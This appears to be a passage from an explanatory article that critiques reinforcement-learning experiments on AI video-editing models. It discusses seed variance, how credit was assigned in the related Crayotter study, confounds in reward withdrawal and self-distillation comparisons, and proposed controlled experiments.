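All the video-editing runs used the same random seed, 42. Testing each task four times reduces the luck in a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much training with another seed would change the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed, and average accuracy varied over a range of 7.7 points. That was supervised fine-tuning on other tasks, and three runs give only a rough estimate. Still, chance could easily explain the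 decayed run's lead over outcome-only training, which is 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. The fixed run's shortfall is 7.9 points. Chance is a poor explanation for the 24-point collapse under turn-level suggestions.

A related study suggests that single runs vary in video editing too. In *Crayotter*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained another 9-billion-parameter editor, which scored 1.0% on a video-editing benchmark before training. All the trained versions received rule-based process rewards, and most also received credit based on how the finished video ranked against others for the same task. Placing this credit on particular editing segments gave a score of 15.7%, placing it all at the end gave 12.0%, and leaving it out gave 13.7%. Three human judges preferred the videos from the version with segment-level credit to those from the version with credit at the end in only 51.6% of comparisons.

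The first version also received credit in 49% of its training attempts and the second in only 11%, so the amount of credit differed as well as its location. Three other versions received credit in at most 0.3% of attempts, so their training was almost the same as training without credit. They scored 10.9%, 11.0% and 12.5%, up to 2.8 points below the version trained without credit, while segment-level credit beat that version by only 2.0 points.

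Zhao, Cao and Hu also chose when to withdraw process rewards after seeing the fixed run go wrong. They based the choice on training rewards, not test scores, which limits the problem. But a developer with a new task wouldn't know in advance to start the withdrawal at update 20, and nobody has tested whether the same interval works elsewhere.

The comparison between rewards and self-distillation is even less controlled, because the reward runs sampled eight attempts per task and the self-distillation runs sampled one. Over 50 updates, the totals were about 6,400 attempts and 800. Zhao, Cao and Hu therefore describe their results as comparisons of whole training recipes.

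### A cleaner experiment

Adding a process reward made the feedback more localised, but it also introduced a second judge with its own criteria for good editing. A better control would keep that judge and average its scores over each attempt, so that every turn got the same process advantage. If the model still failed to finish, the cause would be the judge's criteria rather than the turn-level scoring.

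A cleaner test of withdrawal would give both runs the same total process reward. Over the 50 updates, the process weights sum to about 11 in the decayed run and 25 in the fixed run. A constant weight of 0.22 would match the decayed run's total.

| Question | Runs to compare | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Does localisation matter? | Process scores for each turn, or their average over the attempt | The judge, its scores and their weight |
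| Does early withdrawal matter? | Process rewards that stop by update 30, or a constant weight of 0.22 | The total process weight |
| Does the content of the advice matter? | Suggestions written before the turn, or diagnoses written afterwards | The writer, the length, the loss and how far training moves the model |

Each comparison would need several seeds and the same number of attempts per task. The researchers would have to fix the withdrawal schedule before seeing the test films, and people would have to judge at least some of the Fine Cut videos.
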